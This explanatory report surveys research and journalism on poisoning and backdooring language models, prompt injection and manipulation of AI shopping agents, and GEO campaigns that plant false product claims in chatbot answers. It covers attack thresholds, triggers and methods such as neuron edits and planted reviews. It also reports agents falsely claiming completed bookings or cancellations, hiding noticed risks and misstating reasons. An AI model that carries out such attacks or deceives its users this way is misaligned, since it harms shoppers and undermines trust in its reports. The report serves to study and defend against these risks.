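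The backdoor in these 72 models was meant to make them output random text, rather than lies, when the trigger appeared. The team chose random text because it is easy to measure in a model that has only been through pretraining. They measured it using perplexity, which is how unpredictable a piece of text is. An increase of 50 meant visibly degraded text, and the successful attacks produced increases of more than 200. Gibberish could disable a rival's assistant, but it wouldn't persuade anyone to buy a product.

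Two smaller sets of experiments tested more purposeful behaviour. In the first, the team resumed the pretraining of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German when the trigger appeared. In the second, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger and refuse those that didn't. In both cases the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. For Llama, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The models also behaved normally when a phrase merely resembled the trigger, so a tester could come close to guessing it without seeing anything unusual.

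None of these behaviours involves telling a plausible falsehood about a particular product. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviour needs more examples, and whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. They say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. The study therefore doesn't show that 250 web pages could make a commercial chatbot lie about a recall.

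Boisvert and colleagues provide a second estimate of how many poisoned examples an attacker needs, this time for a backdoor useful to criminals, which made an agent send a user's private information to an outside server. In the customer-service setting, 40 poisoned examples had no effect and 80 gave a success rate of only 1.02%, but 100 gave 97.13%. On web tasks, the backdoor first appeared at about 225 examples, and 454 gave a success rate of 99.1%. The number needed is again in the hundreds or below. The threshold is also sharp, and an outsider who can't see the developer's training data would have to guess where it lies.

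### Whether larger models are more susceptible

Bowen and colleagues examined model size more directly. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which between 0.5% and 2% were poisoned. One kind of poison taught models to comply with harmful requests, another taught them to be hostile to a named politician, and the third planted the code backdoor. The researchers then scored how much each model's behaviour had changed.

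Larger models generally learned more of the harmful behaviour. After five passes through the data, the trend was statistically significant for harmful requests and political hostility. For the code backdoor, the hardest kind of poisoning to notice, the trend was in the same direction but could have been chance (p = 0.129).

Google's Gemma-2 family showed the opposite trend, with larger versions apparently less susceptible. Bowen and colleagues can't tell whether the large versions are unusually robust or the small ones unusually weak, though the smallest Gemma-2 was more vulnerable than other models of its size. Without Gemma-2, the general trend was significant for all three kinds of poison in almost every measurement. But one family in eight is a substantial exception, which suggests that something other than size also matters.

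These results fit with the 250-document study. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution from their larger training sets. Boisvert and colleagues found a similar pattern up to 7 billion parameters. With 200 poisoned examples, their attack succeeded 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and more than 99% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. At 7 billion, the success rate was already too close to 100% to rise much further with size.

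Of the three kinds of poisoned data that Bowen and colleagues tested, the political kind is closest to commercial fraud, because it turns a model against one named subject. After fine-tuning on it, GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored near the maximum for bias. OpenAI's moderation system disabled the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, so the company's checks caught some of the poisoning but not all of it.

### Promotion, recommendations and medical advice

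In 2023, Manli Shu and colleagues planted product promotion in instruction data, the examples that teach a model to follow requests. Boisvert and colleagues cite that work as evidence that poisoned data can force a model to include particular terms in its answers. According to Souly and colleagues, Alexander Wan's group needed as few as 100 poisoned examples that same year to make a model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. Both experiments used models that are now very old. Neither demonstrated fraud, since an assistant can keep mentioning a brand without saying anything false about it.

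Ning and colleagues applied the attack to recommender systems, the software that chooses which products, films or songs to show a customer. Some newer recommenders use a language model that reads the customer's history and a list of candidate items, then picks one. In their attack, BadRec, the trigger is a small addition to an item's title. The poisoned training data contains invented customers who always end up choosing items with that addition, so the model learns to recommend those items whatever the real customer likes.

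The researchers tested this on datasets of music, films and video games. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the recommender called LLaRA picked the marked item between 95.7% and 100% of the time. The poisoning did not make its ordinary recommendations worse, so an operator checking accuracy would have had no reason to suspect it. On the film data, the unpoisoned system's first choice was right 41% of the time, compared with 43% to 47% for the poisoned versions.

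This is a more realistic commercial scheme than most. Ning and colleagues imagine an employee who plants the backdoor and sells the trigger to retailers, who add it to their listings. The trigger is publicly visible, unlike a secret phrase in a private conversation, so an investigator could notice that oddly titled products were doing suspiciously well. The experiment measured only what the system recommended and did not involve customers deciding whether to buy.

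The most relevant experiment on concealed danger is in medicine. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. When they replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation, the resulting models were more likely to produce medical errors. The attack used no secret trigger, so anyone who asked about an affected subject could get the bad information.

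The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* gives enough detail to estimate how many false articles the attack required. The larger models in the study had 4 billion parameters and trained on about 105 billion tokens, so poisoning 0.001% of the data took roughly a million tokens, or about 1,700 articles averaging 600 tokens each. The team used a chatbot to generate 50,000 articles for less than $100, so 1,700 would cost under $4. While 1,700 articles is more than the 250 documents that produced gibberish, the two numbers aren't directly comparable because the studies used different models and measured different behaviour.

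The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks, which include multiple-choice questions from medical exams. The researchers found the harm by having people read hundreds of passages the models had written. A model can evidently choose the right option in an exam and still write something dangerous about a vaccine or a drug. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports a similar result for GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model, which scored close to clean versions on three medical benchmarks after fine-tuning on poisoned medical data.

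Alber and colleagues also built a check that compares a model's statements with a database of established medical relationships, and it caught 91.9% of harmful content. No equally authoritative database covers every product's faults, although official recall lists would cover some of them.

### Poison that reaches an agent's training data

Developers often fine-tune a cheaper student model on recordings of a stronger teacher agent browsing websites and using tools. Boisvert and colleagues used this practice to poison training data without editing the dataset directly. They planted instructions in web pages and tool results, as in an indirect prompt injection, and the teacher followed them in some of the recordings. The student model learned from those recordings to follow such instructions too.

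This training raised the rate at which the planted instructions worked on the student from 17% to 100% in the customer-service setting and from 41% to 91.65% on web tasks. The student's success rate on customer-service tasks also rose, from about 23% to 44%, so a developer would probably have been pleased with the new data. In the web experiment, the poisoned recordings had to get past two automated checks, one that assigned each recording a goal and another that judged its quality.

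Even after the original page disappears, the student remains unusually likely to follow the same instructions when they appear elsewhere. The attacker still has to place the instructions somewhere the student will read, so this version suits a seller who controls product listings better than a criminal who wants a backdoor that customers trigger themselves.

Microsoft published two accounts of tampered agents in November 2026. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters) can make coding agents act against their users. One possible result is remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs on someone else's computer. This could do more harm than a bad purchase recommendation because it could expose everything on a developer's machine.

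Tampering may not require training. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), researchers turned a capable agent into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units that make up the model. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the altered agent executes an attacker's command when a particular trigger appears. Microsoft also found that leading AI agents could spot the anomalous edits. The attacker doesn't have to retrain the model, but somebody still has to download and use the altered agent.

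### Triggers that are hard to search for

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025) suggests that a reviewer looking through poisoned training data may find neither the trigger nor any examples that look malicious. According to Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026), the researchers trained a model on the goals of the good Terminator from the second film. When they told the model it was the year in which the villain of the first film arrives, it adopted the villain's goals instead. The model derived both the trigger and the behaviour from what it had already learned about the films. The researchers call this an inductive backdoor.

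In a related experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on 90 personal details that match Hitler's biography. Each detail was harmless and not enough on its own to identify him, so someone checking the examples one at a time would have found nothing to remove. The model still took on his persona and became broadly misaligned. This kind of learning is hard to predict, which is a drawback for a fraudster. The experiments produced dramatic changes of character, but a seller needs a much subtler change, such as a steady preference for one heater.

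The speaker-activated backdoors of October 2026 pose a different problem because the trigger is a person's natural voice, which never appears in a transcript. Krčo and colleagues used two minutes of genuine recordings of one target, supplemented by synthetic speech, to make the speech recogniser Whisper-medium produce their chosen output on 90.2% of new recordings of that person and 1.7% of recordings of other people. For another recogniser, Parakeet, the figures were 97.0% and 0%.

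The attack was less dependable in other tests. For four other targets, its average success rate on Whisper-medium was between 49.9% and 67.7%. False activations rose to 10.9% for the voices most similar to one of the targets. When the researchers limited the audio to telephone frequencies, success against the first target fell from 90.2% to 53.2%, and results differed greatly between training runs.

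They also tried reversing the meaning of what the target said by adding or removing a "not". This is closer to deception than inserting an obvious phrase, because the transcript still looks like something the person might have said. The attack worked only 35% of the time, and it made the model worse at transcribing everybody else. On one standard test, the model's share of wrong words rose from 6.7% to 19.7%.

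The bank-transfer test required two steps to work. Whisper-medium inserted the fraudulent request into 93.2% of the target's transcripts. Between 47.9% and 82.3% of those transcripts then led to a transfer, depending on the agent that received them. Multiplying the two rates gives a rough success rate of 45% to 77% for each recording, which is alarming because one success may be enough for an attacker.

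### Getting the poison in

Nearly all of these researchers gave themselves the access that a real attacker would have to obtain. That is reasonable for studying what an attacker can do with access, but a success rate of 97% applies only to attacks where the attacker already has it. The table lists what each team did separately from what it showed about obtaining access.

| Experiment | Access the researchers gave themselves | What they showed about getting it |
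|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 250 documents | Control of some pretraining data | Nothing new; they rely on earlier work about altering the public web |
| Bowen and colleagues, model size | Control of the fine-tuning data | A paying customer could fine-tune some OpenAI models on poisoned data; nothing about outsiders |
| Ning and colleagues, BadRec | Ability to add invented customers to the training data | Nothing; they suggest insiders, fake users or outsourced training |
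| Alber and colleagues, medical misinformation | Ability to mix false articles into the training text | Which public sources accept material without careful checks |
| Boisvert and colleagues, tampered starting model | A model they had poisoned themselves | Nothing; they assume a developer downloads it |
| Boisvert and colleagues, planted web content | Control of pages and tools that the teacher agent used | Poison can pass from a page into training data, inside a test environment |
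| Krčo and colleagues, voices | Control of fine-tuning | Nothing; they assume an insider, a compromised provider or a poisoned training stage |

For pretraining data, the assumption is fairly plausible. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text taken from Wikipedia. That would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical public training set. This share is about 1,700 times as large as the share that 250 documents made up of the largest models' training data. However, a developer's filters might remove some of the planted text before training.

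A subject's vulnerability to poisoning also depends on where its information comes from. In their supplement, Alber and colleagues class general web pages, question-and-answer sites and video subtitles as vulnerable because anyone can add to them, and medical journal databases as stable. Most of the medical content in The Pile came from stable sources, but the attack still worked. Product information comes largely from sellers, reviewers and forums, so it is probably less protected than medical information.

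There is less evidence that anyone could get a tampered model into use. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* describes a demonstration in which someone uploaded a tampered version of the open-weight model GPT-J to Hugging Face. This shows only that a person can publish such a model. It would be harder to get a retailer or its software supplier to choose it over the many models from well-known companies.

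A dishonest seller may find it easiest to attack a system that keeps learning from its customers. The fake customers in BadRec did only what a real account holder could do, and the real poisoning cases that NIST describes also involved systems that kept learning after release. But shops already have another reason to look for fake accounts, because sellers use them to post reviews, and Ning and colleagues did not test whether such checks would catch their fake customers.

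## Staged tests of shopping agents

A seller who can't tamper with an assistant's training can still influence it, because a shopping agent reads sellers' pages before it buys. To measure this influence, researchers have built mock shops and markets where agents spend pretend money.

### From the request to the payment

A shopping agent is a program that runs in a loop. Kankaala, in *Can AI Shopping Agents Be Trusted?*, explains that the program asks a language model what to do next, carries out the answer and asks again until the job is finished. Suppose a user wants a quiet heater for under $80. The agent then goes through roughly these stages:

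| Stage | What the agent does | What a seller can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Turns the request into a query and reads the results | Titles, short descriptions, paid placement |
| Inspection | Opens product pages and reads details and reviews | Descriptions, images, planted reviews |
| Questions | In some markets, messages the seller's own agent and receives offers | The replies, and how fast they arrive |
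| Choice | Compares the options and picks one | Nothing new, but the model still has the seller's earlier text in front of it |
| Checkout | Fills in forms, accepts or removes extras, and pays | On the seller's own site, the form fields, preselected extras, fees and terms |
| Report | Tells the user what it bought and why | Nothing directly, though earlier text may shape the account |

PYMNTS's *The Web Is Gaslighting AI Agents and Nobody Can Tell* explains that agents can process a page's underlying code as well as the text shoppers see, and that live malicious pages already hide instructions in that code.

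A manipulated purchase can go wrong in three ways. The agent may pick a worse product. It may do something the user never authorised, such as giving a stranger the user's date of birth. Or it may tell the user something false about what it bought or why. A single success rate tends to merge these failures, although one can happen without the others. For example, an agent could buy the right heater and describe it accurately, but leak the buyer's details during the purchase.

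### Picking a worse product

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested how AI agents choose products in a mock shop called ACES. Each agent saw a page of eight products based on real Amazon listings, arranged in two rows of four, and picked one for "a typical person". The researchers randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and tags. The table shows their estimates for a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which another AI model rewrote one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent.

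| Shopping model | Chosen with a "Sponsored" tag | Chosen with an "Overall Pick" tag | Chosen with a rating 0.1 higher | Average gain in market share from a rewritten description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.9% | 24.3% | 15.4% | 2.7 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 19.9% | 20.3% | 5.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.9% | 42.6% | 16.0% | 4.8 points |

The rewriting model was told not to invent features, so this was closer to honest generative engine optimisation than to fraud. Most rewrites made no clear difference, but one raised a phone cover's share of Gemini's purchases by 23.6 percentage points. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row also made Claude about five times as likely to choose it, and telling agents to ignore position did little to reduce the effect. These results don't prove that buyers got worse products, because the imaginary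 buyer had stated no preferences.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built mainly at Microsoft, where customers' agents dealt with agents representing restaurants or contractors. Each customer wanted particular items and amenities at the lowest price. In the manipulation test, a business's description included fake awards, invented popularity claims, scare stories about competitors, or prompt injections aimed at customers' agents.

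Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost completely unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, although the more aggressive injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. Injected instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, to send every payment to the dishonest business. Fake awards and popularity claims also worked well on the two open-weight models.

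Even the agents that resisted lies shopped carelessly. Every model chose the first offer it received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never took the third. A business could gain more by answering quickly than by improving its prices, without deceiving anyone.

In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) tested how far a marketplace can steer agents while showing them only true information. They built nine simulated marketplaces and wrote requests, each with exactly one best product. They ran each task in a neutral version of the shop and in a version with eight common sales practices, including sponsored placement, costs that appear late and preselected extras. Across five model families, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral shops and 17.3% of the time in those with the sales practices.

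Sponsored placement did the most harm of any single practice. In the general-retail shop, it cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of best purchases from 100% to 63.3%. This is compatible with the ACES result, because Allouah and colleagues held position constant to measure the effect of the sponsored label, while paid placement also moves the product up the page. When Li and colleagues moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top, its purchases rose from 0 to 48 in 60 runs. Agents had already opened its page in 45 of 60 runs before the move, so greater visibility does not explain the whole increase.

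In *SovereignPA-Bench*, Liu (2026) found a much smaller effect. Across 17 open-weight models, a sponsored label and top position raised bookings of an overpriced option only from 11% to 12%. Liu told the agents to choose the cheapest option that met the user's requirements and showed them six options with prices. The buyers in Li and colleagues' shops also had clear criteria, but their agents had to search about 70 products. A precise request probably protects a buyer better when the agent can see all the options at once.

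Newer models and more reasoning improve agents' purchases but don't make them reliable. In the steered general-retail shop, GPT-5.6 Sol made the best purchase 51.7% of the time at low reasoning effort and 90.0% at high effort, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 all scored at or near zero at low effort. But when Li and colleagues expanded the catalogue to 2,112 products, even the high-effort version failed in all 50 steered runs, compared with a 90.0% success rate in the neutral shop. Each time, it stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and bought an acceptable product rather than the best one. The success rate rose to 80% when the agent had to write down the user's criteria and was given a tool for checking its search before it paid.

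### Acting without the user's permission

*Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two browser agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attacker could change only what a real reviewer or seller can change, such as reviews, ratings and product details. Of the 3,168 attacked runs, 1,872 used planted content, and the rest tampered with the user's request. The planted content achieved the attacker's aim in 41.67% to 68.59% of runs, depending on the agent and model.

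Some of these attacks harmed other sellers, for example by distorting ratings. Others targeted the user, with the aim of causing unwanted purchases, changing orders or obtaining personal data. The attacks on users succeeded in about half of runs, but the task the user had requested went visibly wrong in fewer than a fifth, so a shopper who checked only that the heater had arrived would often miss the harm.

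Planted instructions worked best when they resembled the user's request. Attempts to induce a purchase succeeded in 71% to 79% of runs when the attacker's product was the kind the user wanted, and in about 30% when it was not. F-Secure's head of threat intelligence, Kankaala, saw the same pattern in a 2026 test. She built a mock marketplace and an agent running on Claude Haiku, stored a fictional buyer's personal details in the agent's memory and told it to buy a coat without supervision. The agent seemed to ignore crude commands to abandon its instructions. But after reading a planted review that mentioned a discount, it visited a fake site in 12 of 100 runs and submitted the buyer's name, date of birth and Social Security number. With only 100 runs, the true rate for this set-up could plausibly be from about 7% to 20%.

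Liu's results suggest that a dishonest site may not need injected instructions to collect data. When planted reviews asked for personal details, agents sent the provider at least one of those details in 41% of runs, compared with 0.7% without the reviews. An ordinary-looking form with two unnecessary "recommended" fields had a larger effect, raising the share of runs in which agents overshared from 2.4% to 58%. Even without any pressure from the site, agents in 22% of runs sent a detail that the user had asked to be consulted about.

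In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on scams designed for people rather than machines. They rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and had agents running on six recent models visit them. Agents made the payment or disclosure the scammer wanted in 11% of runs with GPT-5.6 Luna, the lowest rate, and 35% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the highest. They sent money in 28% of payment scams, but gave up passwords, card details or access to cryptocurrency wallets in only 2% of scams seeking them.

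Whether these payments were unauthorised is debatable. The user had asked for the purchase, but not for a deposit to a private individual or a surprise fee. When agents voiced a concern and paid anyway, they usually cited the user's request, and some treated a spending limit as approval of whatever the site charged. Adding one sentence to the request, warning that some sites might be scams, cut payments in such cases from 34% to 2% for the three models tested. It also made agents slightly less likely to finish purchases on legitimate sites.

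A shop can also change the deal partway through a purchase. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026), GPT-5.1 handled pop-ups and banners well but consistently missed altered prices and redirects to another domain. It proceeded to checkout despite abnormal prices, and changing its prompt did not solve the problem.

Retailers could lose money too. Palo Alto Networks Unit 42's *The Invisible Death of Customer Loyalty* describes two hypothetical frauds, which its writers drafted with help from language models. In one, a customer unknowingly pays for a gift card that goes to a criminal, and the retailer faces a disputed charge and an angry customer. In the other, a retailer refunds goods that nobody has properly returned, and losses could mount quickly if criminals automated the process. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against AI fraud, and Unit 42 reports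 no experiment showing that either scheme would work.

### Telling the user something false

There is much less evidence about false reports, and most of it comes from tests designed to measure something else. Liu compared what agents told users with a log of what the agents had done. In 25,670 booking runs, agents claimed 795 times to have made a booking they had never confirmed. One model, OLMo-3.1-32B, accounted for 678 of these claims, and the other sixteen made them in about 0.5% of their runs.

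Cancellations produced more false reports. Liu's simulated companies used discount offers, an option to pause and an exit survey to obstruct customers who wanted to leave. Nine of the 17 models cancelled every time. The others failed 440 times, and in 184 of those cases the agent told the user that the subscription was cancelled, so the user would have kept paying for it. Liu blames the obstruction. Of these tests, this one comes closest to showing a business's page causing an agent to misinform its user, but three weak models produced 153 of the 184 false reports, and they may instead have lost track of what they had done.

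Wu and colleagues recorded false reports in no more than about 1% of runs on scam sites. However, they counted false reports only when the agent had neither fallen for the scam nor warned the user, so the figure is weak evidence of how honestly agents described the bad purchases they did make. Agents more often left out risks they had noticed. In 164 of 220 runs in which an agent noted a specific risk and went ahead, it mentioned the concern in its private reasoning but in none of its messages. Kankaala's agent almost never disclosed that it had given away personal data, and reported only that it couldn't find or use the discount code. Both are deception by omission, although Kankaala's case involves at most a dozen runs.

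There is even less evidence about agents giving false reasons for their purchases. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol for products that did well on two equally important features. In 86 of 100 runs, it bought the inspected product that was best on the feature mentioned first, and explained that the user wanted to prioritise that feature. This explanation was false, but no seller had prompted it.

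In a role-play from *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), a model playing a personal shopper was told in its instructions that it had earlier chosen items that earned it secret commissions. When the customer asked why everything came from one expensive brand, the model planned in its reasoning to talk about quality and craftsmanship and avoid mentioning the commissions. This is a single example, and its script supplied both the misconduct and the reason to hide it. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) reports a similar lapse in a negotiation game. An agent misreported an offer, and its user approved the deal on that basis. The agent then blamed the system for the discrepancy, although its reasoning showed that it had recognised its own mistake.

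Agents therefore sometimes misreport what they have done. But none of these experiments measured whether a seller's text can make an agent lie about why it chose a product. Such a lie would be hard for a shopper to catch, since the agent may hold the only evidence. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) gives the example of a booking where only the agent had recorded the terms shown.

### How well the results carry over to real shops

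The shops were simpler than real ones, which could bias the results in either direction. ACES had no product pages to open. Magentic Marketplace used invented customers and businesses that did not learn from bad experiences, whereas a real marketplace might ban a seller after complaints. Li and colleagues switched on all eight sales practices at once in their shops, and they describe this as a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents fail in practice. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, ensured that a warning sign was visible before each payment, while many real scams show none until the goods fail to arrive.

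Results can also go out of date quickly. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference in ACES switched from the bottom row to the top. Newer models are also not necessarily safer in every respect. Wang and colleagues' attack succeeded in 97.2% of runs when the agent started at the planted text, but in 70.8% when it had to navigate there from the shop's homepage. The difference arose largely because some agents got stuck before reaching the text, so a more competent agent might encounter more attacks.

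Testers choose the bait, and some also work for companies that sell defences. Kankaala says she gave her agent vague instructions and an older, cheaper model. She argues that businesses will make similar choices to save money, which is plausible but untested. Academic researchers also select their attacks. Wang and colleagues kept 22 attack designs from a much larger pool after pilot runs, so their success rates apply only to attacks that had already proved workable.

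Most of these experiments put a company's model inside homemade or open-source agent software. A finished commercial product may add filters or ask the customer to approve each payment, and the tests show little about how much that would help. They also don't show whether delegating is riskier than shopping for oneself. Neither Allouah and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues compared agents with human shoppers, and people also click on the top result and fall for fake shops.

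## Manipulated product advice observed on the open web

The mock shops show what a dishonest seller could do to an assistant. On the open web, investigators have caught real companies trying to influence the assistants people already use, and reporters have got popular chatbots to repeat made-up claims. None of these investigations identified a customer who lost money by believing a false answer.

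### Companies that write themselves into an assistant's memory

In February 2026, Microsoft described a promotional form of memory poisoning, which its security researchers call AI recommendation poisoning. A web page displays a button that offers to summarise the page with AI. The button is a link that opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already typed in. In the cases Microsoft collected, the request combined a useful task, such as a summary, with an instruction to remember the company being promoted, usually as a trusted source.

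The assistant receives the button's whole request as if the user had written it, so a defence that relies on telling the user's words from a stranger's would probably miss it. A planted review arrives as part of a web page, where a well-designed assistant can treat any instructions with suspicion.

Over 60 days, the researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. All the companies were real businesses, not hackers or scammers, and one sold security products. Most wanted the assistant to treat them as an authority on their subject, but the most aggressive tried to store a complete sales pitch, with product features. Free tools, including website plugins, generate buttons with these links, so a marketing department can do this without technical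 skill.

Microsoft counted attempts and didn't measure how many succeeded. Finding a link in an email doesn't show that anyone clicked it, that the assistant stored the instruction or that a later answer changed. The effects varied by assistant and over time, and in several cases the researchers could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The report's most alarming example is an invented one, in which a finance chief commits millions to a supplier because of a manipulated recommendation.

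The figure of 50 is also a poor guide to how common the practice is. Microsoft does not say how many links it examined, and a search of email would miss links in website buttons that people click but never email to each other.

Whether these companies committed fraud is debatable. A firm that asks an assistant to regard it as trustworthy has not necessarily lied about its products. But it has deliberately led visitors to believe, falsely, that the button only produces a summary and that a later recommendation is the assistant's independent judgement.

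### The fitness tracker that did not exist

A month later, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV showed false product information reaching chatbots' answers. The demonstration, by someone who worked in the GEO industry, was part of CCTV's annual consumer rights programme on March 15, 2026. Huanqiu's *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”?* contains the text of the segment.

The insider bought a GEO program on a shopping site and invented a fitness wristband called Apollo-9. He gave it absurd features, such as "quantum entanglement sensing" and a battery life on the scale of a black hole. The program wrote more than ten promotional articles, with made-up customer feedback and ratings, and published two of them through accounts he had prepared. Two hours later he asked a chatbot about the Apollo-9. The chatbot repeated the impossible features and recommended the wristband for middle-aged and older people. Its source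 was one of the articles from that morning.

He then published 11 more articles over three days: eight posed as expert reviews, two as industry rankings and one as a user's review. When he asked for a good health wristband without naming one, two chatbots placed the Apollo-9 near the top of their lists.

The second result is much more worrying for shoppers than the first. Nobody else had written about the Apollo-9, so a chatbot that searched for the name could find only the fake articles. A shopper would be more likely to ask for a good wristband in general, and the Apollo-9 had to displace real products to appear in that answer. Some press coverage merged the two results. Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, reported that two chatbots recommended the wristband within hours, but according to the broadcaster's own account, the recommendations took three days.

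This was a television demonstration, not a controlled experiment. CCTV did not name the chatbots or say how many others ignored the fake articles. According to China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, the segment was part of a wider official campaign about "AI poisoning" that warned of both consumer harm and hostile foreign influence. CCTV therefore had reasons to make the danger look dramatic.

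The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) reports that some ordinary users outside the studio still received recommendations for the Apollo-9 the day after the broadcast. Within a few days, most chatbots were telling people that the Apollo-9 was not a real product.

### Why the cause was retrieval

Both Cheng and The Star call this "data poisoning", but the timing makes tampering with training data very unlikely. Collecting text, training a model on it and testing the result takes far longer than a morning, whereas a chatbot can retrieve an article as soon as a search finds it. The chatbot also listed the article as its source.

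The GEO companies' business model also fits this explanation. One salesman told CCTV that chatbots' algorithms change every week, so his firm must keep publishing new articles to hold a client's position. A claim stored in a model's parameters would not need repeated publishing, at least until the developer replaced the model. Yao Jinxin, a researcher quoted by the World Internet Conference (2026), compares GEO to contaminating the materials an AI system consults rather than rewriting its brain.

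The distinction helps in judging the chatbot companies' defences. According to Cheng, ByteDance said that such systems had not affected its chatbot Doubao, while Alibaba said that its Qwen model's core reasoning ability was unaffected. Even if Alibaba's statement is true, it offers shoppers no reassurance, because a model that reasons well from false articles will still give false advice.

Confusing retrieval with training can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. The English summary of an investigation by Caixin Global, a Chinese business publication, cites the 250-document experiment as confirmation of how serious GEO abuse is. Souly and colleagues' experiment was about pretraining and did not measure how many fake reviews would get a product recommended. Fake articles on the web could later enter a training set, but there is no evidence that this happened with the Apollo-9.

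### What GEO companies charge

Chinese GEO firms sell their services openly, at prices a small manufacturer can afford. In *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks*, Lv gives the price of a single keyword from a late 2025 survey. The other prices in the table come from China Media Project, Caixin Global and a software operator whom CCTV interviewed.

| Service | Price | What the client gets or is promised | Source |
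|---|---|---|---|
| One keyword for three months | 3,600 yuan (about $520) | A place in several chatbots' recommendation lists within seven working days | Lv |
| Three-month subscription on a shopping site | 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,800) | Promotion in chatbots' answers | China Media Project |
| One article on a website | Tens of yuan (a few dollars) | Publication where chatbots may find it | Huanqiu |
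| Shaping what investors hear about a company's results | About 50,000 yuan a quarter (about $7,000), or 20,000 to 30,000 yuan a month | 80–90% of investors who ask a chatbot see the company's version | Caixin Global |

These promises are advertising, and a GEO firm has no obvious way of knowing that 80–90% of investors or shoppers saw the right version. It can ask a chatbot its own test questions, but it can't see what those people ask or which answers they get. Lv notes that the industry has no agreed way of measuring results.

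Caixin Global reported in August 2026 on investors who now question chatbots instead of reading company filings. An executive at a leading GEO firm said listed companies and their public relations advisers meet GEO vendors before announcing earnings. The vendors work out what investors are likely to ask and record how chatbots currently answer. They then spread articles that favour the company's account across the sites that chatbots use. Clients also pay to suppress bad news about themselves and to plant damaging material about competitors.

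Some of this is probably ordinary publicity, but an investor who asks a chatbot about a company's debts may not know that the company helped write the answer. The evidence comes mainly from someone who sells the service and wants it to sound effective, and Caixin Global's summary identifies no investor who traded on a manipulated answer.

The operator of the software behind the Apollo-9 articles also told CCTV that companies that can't improve their own ranking can still pay to have a competitor smeared. He said every business wants to do the poisoning itself and hopes that others won't.

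A more typical customer is a boiler manufacturer in Qingdao, described by The Star, citing Chinese press reports. It bought a six-month package, during which various assistants named it first when people asked them to recommend boilers. The GEO firm had used AI to write articles on the relevant keywords and published them through thousands of accounts. Unlike the wristband, these boilers exist, and they may be good. The reports don't say whether the articles contained falsehoods, so it is unclear whether buyers ended up with a worse boiler than they would have chosen otherwise.

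Estimates of the trade's size are not very useful. The research firm iiMedia put China's GEO market at 34.9 billion yuan (about $5.1 billion) in 2025, up 67% in a year, but that includes honest work such as making a product page clearer. Forecasts for the global market differ more than tenfold. iiMedia expects it to reach $266.3 billion by 2030, while Global Info Research expects $7.3 billion by 2031.

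### A false claim about side effects

The best-documented case of a concealed danger comes from an investigation the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published in February 2026. Google's AI answers repeated a seller's claim that its cannabis gummies were "free from side effects", which Gizmodo points out is false. This is more serious than the invented wristband because people can buy the gummies, and someone who believes the answer may take them without checking for risks.

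The case is also hard to classify, because the seller may have written the page to influence AI answers or may simply have made a false claim to its customers that Google's system picked up. The effect on the reader is the same either way. A sceptical customer on the seller's site would see who was making the claim, but in Google's summary it reads like the finding of a neutral party.

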